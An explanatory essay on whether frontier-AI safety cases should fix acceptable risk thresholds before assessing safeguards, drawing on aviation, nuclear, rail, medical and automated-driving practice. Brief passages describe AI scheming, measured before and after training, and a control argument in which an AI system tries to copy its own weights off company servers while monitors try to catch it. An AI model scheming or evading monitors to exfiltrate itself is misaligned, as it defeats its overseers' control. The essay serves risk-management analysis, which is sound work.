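# Should AI safety cases fix acceptable risk thresholds before assessing mitigations?

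## What is a safety case, and what does it mean to set the threshold first?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and carmaking, healthcare and high-rise building safety followed. Since 2024, researchers have been trying to apply it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind both wrote safety cases into their safety policies.

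Somebody has to decide what "acceptably" safe means. In the threshold-first order, a developer fixes the acceptable level of risk before assessing its safeguards. In the mitigation-first order, it assesses the safeguards and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope specifies the system and its conditions of use, such as who can access the model and which safeguards are running. The objectives are the requirements the system must meet to count as safe enough. Arguments break those objectives into smaller claims, and evidence such as test results and expert assessments supports the smallest ones. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

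A safety case concerns one system, while a frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from all its most capable models. Buhl and colleagues hold that a safety case must show that the developer followed its framework and also explain why following it keeps risk acceptable.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote out a full case for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could, without safeguards, help novices cause large-scale harm. Cut down, it runs like this:

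- **Top claim:** with its safeguards, the assistant does not increase a certain class of risks above a threshold T.
  - **Sub-claim:** the assistant can add to those risks only by helping novices along one particular pathway. *Evidence:* experts' reading of tests for dangerous capabilities.
  - **Sub-claim:** along that pathway the added risk stays below T, provided the safeguards stay on and the developer follows its procedures.
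    - Tests of the safeguards give a cautious upper bound on the risk one month ahead. *Evidence:* results from a red team, people paid to break through the safeguards.
    - That bound is below T.
    - The developer will correct the deployment within a month if the risk climbs towards T. *Evidence:* its written procedures.
  - **Sub-claim:** the safeguards will stay in place for the whole deployment. *Evidence:* the procedures again, and the lack of any outsider likely to be able and willing to remove the safeguards.

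The threshold T defines "acceptably safe". Clymer and colleagues don't give it a value, and they leave open whether to count deaths or money. Without a value for T, a reviewer could still check whether the red team was competent and whether the upper bound is cautious, but not whether the top claim is true.

Engineers often draw such a case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) explains that in this notation a "goal" is a claim, a "strategy" is the step that splits it into sub-claims, and a "solution" is a piece of evidence. A "context" box attaches to a claim and specifies how to interpret it. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) gives the definition of an acceptably secure system as an example of what goes in that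 box. The standard for what counts as acceptable is therefore separate from the chain of evidence, and somebody has to supply it from elsewhere.

### Risk and its limits

Safety in this sense allows for some risk. For road vehicles, it means the absence of unreasonable risk. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) notes that the safety argument therefore depends on the risk that remains.

Risk is the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people and a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an accident that kills one person both come to 0.001 expected deaths a year, but a regulator may not want to treat them alike. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observe that regulators seem to set thresholds as several pairs of likelihood and severity more often than as a single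 expected value, at least for deaths.

A mitigation, or safeguard, is any measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of harm, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Inherent risk is the risk before mitigations, and residual risk is what remains after them. Feakins and colleagues give an example from work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception. A training method cut the rate of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. These rates describe only the likelihood part of the inherent and residual risk, respectively. Assessing either risk also requires an estimate of how much harm an episode of scheming would do.

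A risk acceptance criterion is any rule for deciding whether to accept a risk. It need not contain a number, since a regulator can require the best available technology or require that risk be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A risk threshold is a criterion that sets a limit on likelihood and severity. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for a frontier model, under which the risk is unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people reaches one in ten million.

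A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer's policy calls for further safeguards. One example could be the ability to give usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. A capability threshold does not set how much risk may remain after those safeguards are added. The term is easily confused with "risk threshold", and Koessler and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 2023 policy called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds".

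### One set of results, two decisions

The example by Clymer and colleagues includes a formula for the yearly risk:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts to cause the harm in a year, and *D* is the damage from each success. The function *f(t)* describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p(t)* is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. The integral is the average chance that an attempt succeeds. In this model, safeguards slow attackers down without changing *a* or *D*. An attacker who has to get around refusals and account bans needs longer to reach the same chance of success, and some will give up before then.

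The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and subtracts it from R with the assistant. The result is the marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline.

Suppose a developer expects ten attempts a year, each of which would kill 1,000 people if it succeeded, and its tests point to these chances of success:

| Situation | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected deaths a year | Added by the assistant |
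|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | none |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1 in 100 | 100 | 99 (inherent risk) |
| Assistant with safeguards | 1 in 2,000 | 5 | 4 (residual risk) |

In the threshold-first order, the developer writes down before the red team starts that it will not deploy an assistant that adds more than two expected deaths a year. The tests then produce an estimate of four, so the developer does not deploy. Instead, it strengthens the safeguards and tests again, or offers the assistant to fewer people.

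When mitigations are assessed first, the developer has not set a threshold of two. Its managers see that the safeguards removed about 96% of the added risk. They ask what a further cut would cost and how much good the assistant would do, then decide whether four is acceptable. Feakins and colleagues explain that in established safety practice, a "risk owner" makes this sort of choice, either accepting the residual risk or spending more to reduce it. If the managers accept it, the assistant ships, even though the same evidence held it back when the threshold was set first.

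Setting the threshold before or after assessing mitigations would probably lead to the same decision if the residual risk were 0.1 added deaths, or 60. The decisions differ when the residual risk falls between the limit the developer would have written beforehand and the limit it would accept afterwards. Either limit can be the higher one. Suppose the tests put the residual risk at four added deaths. A developer that had written down a limit of five would ship the assistant. Managers with no prior limit, who learn from the tests that a week's work on one filter would halve the figure, might hold the assistant back until that work is done.

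Even when the threshold is set first, a number alone does not fully settle whether the risk is acceptable. Clymer and colleagues call their formula a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. If the developer's estimate of four is the middle of a range from one to twelve, the estimate falls below a limit of five but the top of the range exceeds it. So the developer also has to decide in advance which figure to compare with the limit. The example case uses a cautious upper bound.

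### Revising the threshold and the safeguards together

In ordinary risk management, an organisation estimates the risk, compares it with a limit it set beforehand, adds safeguards if the risk is too high, and repeats the process. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the same cycle, with the criteria set at the planning stage and applied later. The process remains threshold-first however often it repeats, because the limit stays fixed.

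A third possibility is that the developer also revises the limit. Suppose it treats its limit of two expected deaths as provisional. The first tests give an estimate of four, and the red team finds a second pathway to harm that nobody had modelled. The developer adds a filter, changes the limit to three expected deaths across both pathways, and tests again. Ziosi and colleagues find that existing guidance treats setting objectives as an early planning task but also recommends continuous refinement. They list how to stage and revise objectives over time as an open problem.

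Rounds of this sort can be close to either order. Taken by itself, each round is threshold-first if the developer sets the new limit before the next tests, and mitigation-first if it sets the limit after seeing that round's results. Feakins and colleagues stress that a safety case should run from the start of development until the system's retirement, so results keep arriving and the issue comes up often in practice.

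### Four meanings of "first"

A threshold can come first in the logic of the argument, because the top claim is that the risk is below T, and nobody can evaluate that claim until T is defined. Every complete safety case meets this condition, even one in which T was chosen after the results came in. Some policies do not meet it. Google's 2018 AI principles promised that where there was a material risk of harm, the company would proceed only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Koessler and colleagues read this as a risk threshold, "albeit a very vague one". Although Google made the promise early and in public, a safety case could not have used it as T without much more work.

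Coming first in time is a different matter, and means that somebody wrote the limit down before seeing the results. Only the results on safeguards bear on whether a threshold came before the assessment of mitigations. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the hypothetical developer already knows from capability tests that its assistant is dangerous without safeguards when it sets a number for T, its risk limit. It therefore sets the limit after learning about the inherent risk but before seeing how well the safeguards work.

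A developer can also set a threshold early but keep it secret. For example, it might record "two expected deaths a year" in the minutes of a board meeting in March and run its red team in May. The threshold was set before the results, but outsiders who first hear of it in June have only the developer's word for the date.

Whether the limit binds depends on whether a result above it stops the deployment and whether the developer may rewrite it after seeing the result. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe commits to stopping. It deploys nothing with an estimated risk above T, and after release it must repair the safeguards or restrict access before the risk passes T. Koessler and colleagues recommend that, while risk estimates remain unreliable, thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. A developer that took this advice could publish its limit of two, measure four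 a year later, and still deploy without breaking its own rules.

Conversely, a limit set after testing can still be binding. Managers who accept four after reading the test results can write a limit of five into the conditions of release and withdraw the assistant if a later estimate exceeds it.

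## What do older safety-critical industries settle first?

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power, railways and medical devices normally write down a risk acceptance criterion before they judge their safeguards, but how much that criterion settles varies a good deal. In aviation, it is a number that the design has to meet. A British nuclear operator starts with an upper limit on risk and has to examine its safeguards to find out how far below that limit it must go.

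### The order in the general standards

The most general guidance is the International Organization for Standardization's *Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000. It covers any kind of risk in any organisation. It advises the organisation to specify at the beginning how much risk it may take, and of what type. The organisation then follows the usual cycle of estimating its risks, comparing them with these criteria and treating any that are too high.

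This order puts the threshold first, but only loosely. ISO calls the criteria "dynamic" and recommends reviewing them continually and amending them if necessary. An organisation that relaxed its limit after a disappointing test could claim to be following that advice. The organisation also doesn't have to stop if a risk is above the limit. Where no treatment reduces the risk enough, ISO recommends recording it and keeping it under review. The third edition of ISO's *Risk management*, now a committee draft, will replace the 2018 text.

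Under ISO 31000, an organisation's risk criteria reflect its own values, objectives and resources, but it should also consider its obligations and the views of others. Product safety relies more on society's values. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, for the committees that draft safety standards. It defines tolerable risk as the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society", and safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable.

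Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, a manufacturer identifies the likely users, the intended use and foreseeable misuse, then identifies the hazards and assesses the risk from each. If a risk is not tolerable, the manufacturer reduces it until it is. This assessment depends on a tolerable level of risk, but setting that level is not one of the steps. Guide 51 discusses it separately and lists factors that include cost-effectiveness and a balance between absolute safety and what is achievable. What is achievable depends on which safeguards exist and how well they work, so Guide 51 says the tolerable level must be reviewed when new technology or knowledge makes further improvement affordable.

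Guide 51 therefore allows knowledge about mitigations to inform the threshold. A manufacturer can still face a threshold that was set before it assessed its own mitigations. For example, a committee drafting a standard for electric kettles knows from thousands of earlier kettles what a thermal cut-out can do, and it can use that knowledge to set a limit years before a particular company tests its kettle.

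Descriptions of everyday practice don't always put the risk threshold first. Feakins and colleagues' outline of risk management in safety engineering lists assessing, controlling and monitoring hazards, and then setting an acceptable level of risk. They may not have meant the list as a sequence, but a reader who took it as one would conclude that mitigations come before the threshold.

ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, is more definite about timing. Its process begins with a plan, followed by risk assessment, risk control, an evaluation of the overall residual risk, a review before the device goes on sale, and monitoring of production and use. Top management sets a policy on acceptable risk, and the manufacturer uses it to write criteria for the device into the plan. Van Vroonhoven, the convener of the standard's working group, explains in *Risk management for medical devices and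 the new ISO 14971* that having the criteria in the plan helps to ensure an objective evaluation of the residual risk later.

The criteria allow exceptions. Suppose an implanted heart pump still carries a risk of clotting above the limit, and the manufacturer can find no practicable way to lower it. The manufacturer may then weigh the risk against the pump's benefits, which is a mitigation-first judgement. If the benefits don't outweigh the risk, it can redesign the pump or narrow the intended use, for example by excluding vulnerable patients. Otherwise, van Vroonhoven writes, it must abandon development. So a medical device company can exceed its written limit only if it can show that the benefits outweigh the risk, whereas ISO 31000 would let an organisation record the excess and carry on.

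The manufacturer always considers benefits when judging the overall residual risk, which combines all the individual residual risks. The third edition of ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer's risk management plan to include both the method and the criteria for that judgement. A company can thus decide how it will weigh benefits against risks before it knows the result.

### A number first, then the safeguards

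Aviation has the best-known numerical target. Koessler and colleagues report that in the United States, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

Certification guidance for large aircraft derives its limit for each catastrophic failure from the accident record. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight-hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one in ten million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed, fairly arbitrarily, that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and divided the one in ten million equally among them, which gave each failure a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour.

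Nobody can confirm such a figure by test flying. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 300 years to complete a billion hours. Engineers instead use the target to choose a design. If a flight-control computer fails once in 100,000 hours, one computer alone misses the target by a factor of 10,000. If two such computers fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, which meets the target. Engineers can therefore rule out a single computer before anyone builds the aircraft, and the safety argument then depends on whether the two computers really are independent. Feakins and colleagues similarly argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests.

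Setting a risk threshold early does not help much if engineers misjudge which failures it covers. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, Boeing had classed a mistaken activation of the aircraft's new flight-control software as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed pilots would react within seconds. The one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic failures therefore did not apply, and the software could act on a single faulty sensor.

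IEC 61508, a general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, reduces the step from target to safeguard to a division. Take a chemical reactor that would overpressurise five times in 1,000 years if nothing protected it, and suppose that once in 100,000 years is tolerable. The company plans an automatic shutdown to close the gap:

highest tolerable chance of failure per demand = tolerable rate ÷ unprotected rate = 0.00001 ÷ 0.005 = 0.002

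A demand is an occasion on which the shutdown has to work, so it may fail at most once in 500 demands. Engineers then look up the safety integrity level (SIL) for that figure. For protection that acts only on demand, *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives these bands:

| Safety integrity level | Average chance of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 times |
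| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

A shutdown that fails no more than once in 500 demands falls in level 2, and the level determines how rigorously the engineers must design and check it. They can count regular proof tests and automatic diagnostics towards the figure. If only one overpressure in a million years were tolerable, the same reactor would need a shutdown that fails no more than once in 5,000 demands, which is level 3. If no tolerable rate had been set, the engineers could not calculate how reliable the shutdown must be.

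A company can also begin with the risk to a person. In an exercise from O'Reilly's *Answers to Examples*, the tolerable rate of deaths is 1 in 100,000 a year, but only a tenth of process failures lead to a death, so process failures are tolerable at 1 in 10,000 a year. The process fails 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years. Dividing the tolerable failure rate by this rate again gives 0.002 and level 2. A follow-up exercise puts ten sources of risk in the same place, so each may account for only a tenth of the tolerable rate. If the first process were one of those ten, its protection could fail only once in 5,000 demands, which would require level 3 even though the process would be no more dangerous than before.

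The result is only as good as the two rates that go into it. IEC 61508 gives no specific guidance on what rate is tolerable, so the company or its regulator has to supply one. The unprotected rate invites wishful thinking. If the company claimed that its reactor would overpressurise only five times in 10,000 years, it would get away with level 1. The standard places a limit on such optimism. Unless the reactor's ordinary control system itself meets IEC 61508, the company may not assume that it fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, which is about once in eleven years. (Overpressure can be rarer than that, because not every control failure leads to it.)

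Medical device makers often don't need the unprotected rate. Van Vroonhoven discourages them from estimating the risk of a device without a control that is always part of its design, since nobody will use the device in that form. The makers' criteria apply only to the residual risk. By contrast, engineers following IEC 61508 need the inherent risk to determine how much the safeguard must reduce it.

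The chance of failure on demand describes random hardware failures, such as a valve that sticks. Software doesn't wear out, but a fault in it recurs whenever the same conditions do, so a long run of successes under other conditions is little reassurance. For software, IEC 61508 sets out development methods suited to each safety integrity level, which links the threshold to the safeguard much less directly than for hardware.

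### A ceiling and a duty to go further

Once a design meets a numerical risk target, its designers have little reason to reduce the risk further. The risk researcher Terje Aven has criticised criteria set in advance largely for this reason. British safety law also requires operators to reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), however low it already is.

The English Court of Appeal explained the duty in 1949 in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case about the death of a miner. An employer must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may omit a precaution only if these would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. This is stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit test, which would let the employer refuse a precaution that cost slightly more than it was worth. Neither Parliament nor the courts have fixed a ratio at which disproportion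 becomes gross.

In practice, regulators combine this duty with two numbers that divide risk into three bands. Koessler and colleagues report that in the UK nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 for each year a plant runs, and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000. Between the two figures, the risk is tolerable only if it is ALARP. The limits depend on who bears the risk. Slides by Billarand (2022) for a radiation protection workshop show a level of risk that is tolerable for workers but unacceptable for the public except in exceptional circumstances.

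Suppose a plant exposes each of its 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 50,000 yearly chance of death. That is in the middle band. It amounts to 0.02 expected deaths a year, or 0.6 over the 30 years for which the plant will run. An extra cooling system would halve the risk and so prevent 0.3 deaths. If the operator values preventing a death at £2 million, the system is worth £600,000. Whether the plant may run without it depends on the price:

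- At £200,000, the system costs less than it is worth, and the operator has to install it.
- A price of £1 million exceeds the benefit, but not grossly. The operator would probably still have to pay.
- At £30 million, the cost is 50 times the benefit. The operator can make a strong case for leaving the system out.

The risk to the neighbours is 1 in 50,000 in every case, but it is acceptable when the safeguard is at its highest price and unacceptable when it is at its lowest. To judge whether the risk is acceptable, the operator first has to find out what safeguards are available, how much each would reduce the risk, and what each costs. A regulator can therefore fix the two boundaries and the test of gross disproportion years in advance without being able to tell whether a risk of 1 in 50,000 is acceptable.

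ALARP therefore sets thresholds first for the highest and lowest risks, and considers mitigations first for those in between. A risk above the ceiling is normally unacceptable, however much it would cost to reduce. In the middle band, an operator has no numerical limit to meet and must instead consider what more it could do, so one that would rather not spend money has an interest in overlooking options. An analyst can also start from the belief that the system is already safe and work backwards, as the Nimrod Review (2009) found in the safety case for a British military aircraft lost after a fire.

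Companies can combine ALARP with a numerical target. IEC (2010), the part of IEC 61508 that gives methods for choosing safety integrity levels, includes an annex on ALARP and tolerable risk. The reactor's owner might calculate that level 2 is enough, then find that a second relief valve is cheap enough that they should fit one anyway.

### Comparing with what already runs

French transport engineers have a rule that avoids choosing an acceptable number of deaths. Under GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), a new rail or metro system must be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing system. The rule treats the existing system's risk as accepted because passengers already ride it.

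The word "overall" allows a new system to pass even if it makes one hazard worse. Suppose a metro line with drivers causes three deaths per billion passenger-kilometres, two from collisions and one from falls off the platform. A planned driverless line would cause 0.5 deaths from collisions and 1.5 from falls. It would pass because its total is two, even though its death rate from falls is higher. A rule applied to each hazard separately would reject the line or require platform doors.

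Engineers can set a GAMAB limit before they assess the new line's safeguards. They choose a comparison line and a measure of harm, then take the limit from that line's operating record. The result is effectively a threshold, since "no more than three deaths per billion passenger-kilometres" limits both likelihood and severity. The aviation target also began as a comparison, because regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse than old ones. They turned that comparison into a fixed number, whereas a GAMAB limit tightens as safer lines open and become the standard of comparison.

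The general ISO/IEC standards also allow a manufacturer to evaluate a product's risk by comparing it with similar products. In medicine, van Vroonhoven explains, the comparison continues after a device goes on sale. If a less risky technology appears, the manufacturer has to investigate whether the older device's benefits still outweigh its risks, so a pacemaker could fail the review even if it is as reliable as before.

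The rule requires an existing system that does the same job in similar conditions and has a record long enough to measure, so it can't be used for the first machine of its kind.

### Automated driving

Self-driving cars are the closest existing example of an AI system for which engineers have had to settle these questions. Such a car can cause an accident even when every part is in working order, for instance because its software fails to recognise a pedestrian carrying a large sheet of cardboard. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards like this, which arise from the limits of the intended function. Under the standard, the developer identifies the hazards and specifies acceptance criteria for the residual risk. It then looks for conditions that could trigger a hazard, modifies the design, and tests it against validation targets derived from the criteria. The threshold therefore comes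 before the mitigations, and the developer may base it on ALARP, GAMAB or a comparison with human drivers.

A risk criterion is easy to write down early but can be hard to turn into a validation target. In the United States, road traffic kills roughly one person per 100 million miles driven. If a developer adopts that rate as its limit, it would need about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse. It cannot drive that far before its first release, so it has to argue that simulations, staged tests and the rates of less serious collisions predict the rate of deaths.

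UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products (2020; third edition 2023), requires the developer to state what level of risk is acceptable for its product and defend that choice in the safety case. The standard sets no level itself. The developer must also define performance indicators with limits and keep measuring them after release. If self-driving cars brake hard for no reason more often than the safety case allows, for example, a claim in the case is false and the developer has to deal with it. An independent assessor reviews the safety case and can challenge the threshold or its justification.

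Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, published guidelines in 2025 for approving new releases of its driving software. The decision rests on criteria covering different kinds of evidence, and reviewers consider the release's residual risk across all of them. The criteria mainly concern method, so an outsider can learn what sort of evidence Waymo examines but does not get a list of numerical limits for checking a particular release. In one published test, Waymo compares its software in simulated conflicts with a model of a human driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. This is a stricter standard than average human driving, which includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone.

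Khlaaf and Myers West, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), reject human performance as a measure of acceptable risk. They argue that AI systems fail in ways that are unlike human failures and hard to predict, and so belong under the same risk frameworks as other safety-critical technology. The objection is strong when the measure is a single average. A driverless taxi fleet could match human drivers on deaths per mile, yet one faulty update could cause the same mistake in a thousand cars on the same afternoon. The objection is weaker when a developer uses the human comparison as one criterion among several and sets separate limits on the failures that people don't have.

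### What makes an early target workable

These industries can set targets early partly because they have records of failure. The aviation limit began with an observed accident rate, and IEC 61508 requires a figure for how often the reactor would go wrong without protection. Records can also help them choose the limit itself. Khlaaf and Myers West recount how Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, proposed an upper bound for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, because people normally accept that much risk in routine living. He also proposed a far stricter design target, about a hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone faces from natural hazards. He based both figures on mortality in ordinary life, so he didn't need records of reactor failures to propose them.

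No comparable record exists for the worst harms that developers of frontier AI worry about, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. A developer could still borrow a limit from ordinary life, as Starr did, but would then have difficulty estimating a risk to compare with it. Attackers, unlike sticking valves, can also copy each other's methods. Once somebody finds a way around a filter that failed once in 500 attempts during testing, it may fail nearly every time a month later.

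The calculation stays manageable when a system's uses are limited. The shutdown system has one job in one plant. A medical manufacturer specifies which patients a device is for and who will operate it, and can narrow that list if the residual risk is too high. Driverless taxis operate within mapped areas and under stated conditions, and a developer whose cars have trouble with snow can keep them off the road when it snows. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model's capabilities depend on context, prompts, connected tools and the other systems involved, and that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature. A developer can set one limit for biological attacks and another for cyberattacks, but it cannot divide an overall limit among all the model's uses because it cannot list them all.

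A safety target is harder to abandon when a regulator can refuse permission. An aircraft manufacturer that misses the one-in-a-billion figure cannot just choose a new one, because it needs a certificate from an independent authority. British nuclear operators likewise need a licence. US oversight of automated driving is weaker. Car makers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves driving software before release. Some states, including California, require permits, but a developer still largely chooses its own acceptance criteria and judges its own evidence against them.

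## In what order do proposed safety-case methods for frontier AI take the steps?

Proposed safety-case methods for frontier AI usually start with the developer stating which outcomes must not happen. They are less definite about how likely those outcomes can be before the risk is unacceptable. Depending on the method, that limit comes from a regulator, the developer's existing policy or a comparison with another system. A developer can often get as far as testing its safeguards without a limit.

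### The two papers from 2024

The approach goes back to two papers. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, modelled their method on failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work out how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. (Clymer also led the 2025 example case with the unspecified threshold T.) The method has six steps:

1. Describe everything the developer wants to deploy, including models, other software and staff, and the setting. It might propose to give 1,000 beta testers access through a chat window.
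2. Specify the unacceptable outcomes. "No catastrophe" becomes a list of narrower claims, such as that no AI system will copy its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, off the company's servers.
3. Justify any assumptions about the setting, for instance that outsiders can't steal the weights.
4. Divide the deployment into subsystems, such as one model and the filter that monitors it.
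5. Argue that each subsystem, acting alone, has an acceptably low probability of causing one of the outcomes.
6. Argue that subsystems acting together are also unlikely to cause one.

Step 5 depends on what counts as "acceptably low", but none of the six steps sets that level. The level appears in the paper's definition of a safety case, which requires the estimated probability of a catastrophe during the deployment to be below "an acceptable threshold (for example, 0.1%)". Clymer and colleagues advise the companies and regulators that will use safety cases to tolerate less risk for worse outcomes, so total human disempowerment would have a much lower threshold than an event that kills 10 to 100 people.

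A developer can carry out step 5 without the threshold. Take the outcome in which an AI system copies its own weights, and assume the developer will shut everything down as soon as it catches one attempt. Each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and the monitors catch it with probability *c*. If the system keeps trying and the attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds before the monitors catch it is:

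s ÷ (s + c)

Attempts that fail unnoticed drop out of the formula because they only lead to another try. If red-team exercises put *s* at 1% and *c* at 49%, the result is 2%. If there is also a 10% chance that any system makes a competent attempt during the deployment, the overall risk is 0.2%. (The attempts won't really be independent, since a system can learn from an unnoticed failure. Clymer and colleagues suggest allowing it some practice attempts before measuring *s*.)

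The developer gets 0.2% whether or not anybody has set a limit to compare it with.

The formula belongs to what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument, one of four kinds they illustrate with a robber who might steal a diamond. One might believe the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security service vouches for its safety (deference). A pure inability argument contains no safeguards, so the developer only compares the inherent risk with the threshold. Whether to assess mitigations first becomes a question once a model is capable enough to be dangerous and the developer has to rely on one of the other arguments. Clymer and colleagues expected that to happen as AI systems became more powerful, as did Buhl and colleagues in the other 2024 paper.

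Buhl and colleagues give the acceptable level of risk a place of its own, among the objectives of the safety case. They describe a process that covers the system's whole life:

1. During development, the developer sketches the argument it intends to make. It uses the sketch to choose safeguards within the model, such as filtering the training data, and to find gaps.
2. Before deployment, it completes the case.
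3. An independent reviewer examines the arguments and evidence.
4. The board or a regulator decides whether the system may be deployed.
5. After deployment, the developer tracks whether the claims still hold. It updates the case at intervals or when something happens, such as the discovery of a new way around the safeguards.

The developer needs some objective at step 1 in order to have something to argue for in the sketch. Buhl and colleagues expect a regulator to set it where there is regulation. A developer can also choose its own objective, and the reviewer should then assess both the choice and the argument.

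The objective need not include a number, however. Buhl and colleagues' figure of one in ten million a year was part of a sketch, and they expect early safety cases to use broader objectives, such as "the system does not pose unacceptable risk", or capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk. They think objectives should become more specific and quantitative as methods improve. Until then, a developer could follow all five steps, stating the objective first, and still leave the reviewer to decide what level of risk is "unacceptable" after seeing the mitigations and test results.

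### What followed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body then called the AI Safety Institute, took up the idea in August 2024. That November, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues published *Safety case template for frontier AI*, which developers could fill in to make the inability argument about cyberattacks. AISI describes the argument as showing that a system isn't capable enough to pose "an unacceptable level of risk", so a developer using the template needs to know what level of risk is unacceptable.

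*Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides other groups' safety-case sketches into those that set out to prove some objective and those that start from a technique and explore what assurance it could give. For example, a researcher might start from a monitoring technique and find out how much risk it removes, and someone else can decide later whether that is enough. This order is sensible for research, but a company that used it for a release decision would be assessing mitigations before deciding how much risk is acceptable.

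Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Safety Cases*, proposed using safety cases to carry out the commitments in developers' frontier safety frameworks. A companion post from AISI, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, says that a developer needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, some evidence, and an argument that links the two. The process runs roughly like this:

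1. The developer's framework lays down the conditions for developing and deploying its models.
2. A writer turns the conditions into a claim about one system and supports it with arguments and evidence.
3. A red team looks for faults in the case, then either returns it with comments or passes it on.
4. A decision-maker approves the case or sends it back.

Here the developer supplies the acceptable level of risk at step 1, if its framework contains one, but that level could change later. After the red team returns the case, the writer could improve the evidence, ask for stronger safeguards or weaken the claim. Only a rule against changing the claim would preserve the threshold-first order.

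The first open problem the post lists is how to specify the top-level claim. AISI's researchers therefore agree that a safety case needs a precise definition of "safe", but they don't yet know how a developer should write one.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, offer templates for a wider range of AI systems, including one that helps a government evaluate tenders. Their process involves more organisations:

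1. The developer assesses the risks.
2. At the design stage, it uses the results to decide which claims the safety case must make and what evidence they require.
3. It adds results from testing and monitoring, and updates the case each time.
4. A government body or accredited third party checks the case before approval.
5. A registry keeps the approved versions so that oversight bodies can compare systems and trace changes.

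The developer can include the level of risk in the claims at step 2, before it has tested its controls. Lee and colleagues caution that the claims may change, because developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them in advance. They also think acceptable thresholds are hard to define when people have to infer the severity of a harm that hasn't happened yet. One of their reusable argument patterns covers acceptance against a threshold. Where there is no sound basis for a threshold, a developer can instead argue that its system is "no worse than baseline".

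Whoever picks the comparator therefore sets the acceptable level of risk, perhaps without meaning to. If a panel of officials wrongly rejects 4% of valid tenders and an AI system wrongly rejects 3%, the system passes, even though nobody decided that 4% was acceptable. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that many of the human and automated systems used as baselines were never formally certified. French rail engineers also use an existing system as their limit, but that system has been carrying passengers under public regulation.

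### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety assurance, think this literature uses the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the practice. Their main complaint is about timing. Clymer and colleagues focus on the decision to deploy and say their framework "could also be adapted" to decisions about continuing training. A developer that follows them mostly argues that a finished model is safe because tests haven't found it doing anything terrible. Feakins and colleagues wouldn't accept that argument for an aircraft or for AI. Ziosi and colleagues similarly find that emerging safety practices across frontier AI are often out of line with established risk management.

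The sequence that Feakins and colleagues recommend starts much earlier:

1. Define the system and its context, and identify the hazards.
2. Eliminate as many hazards as possible.
3. Reduce the likelihood or severity of the others.
4. Have the risk owner decide whether to accept what remains.
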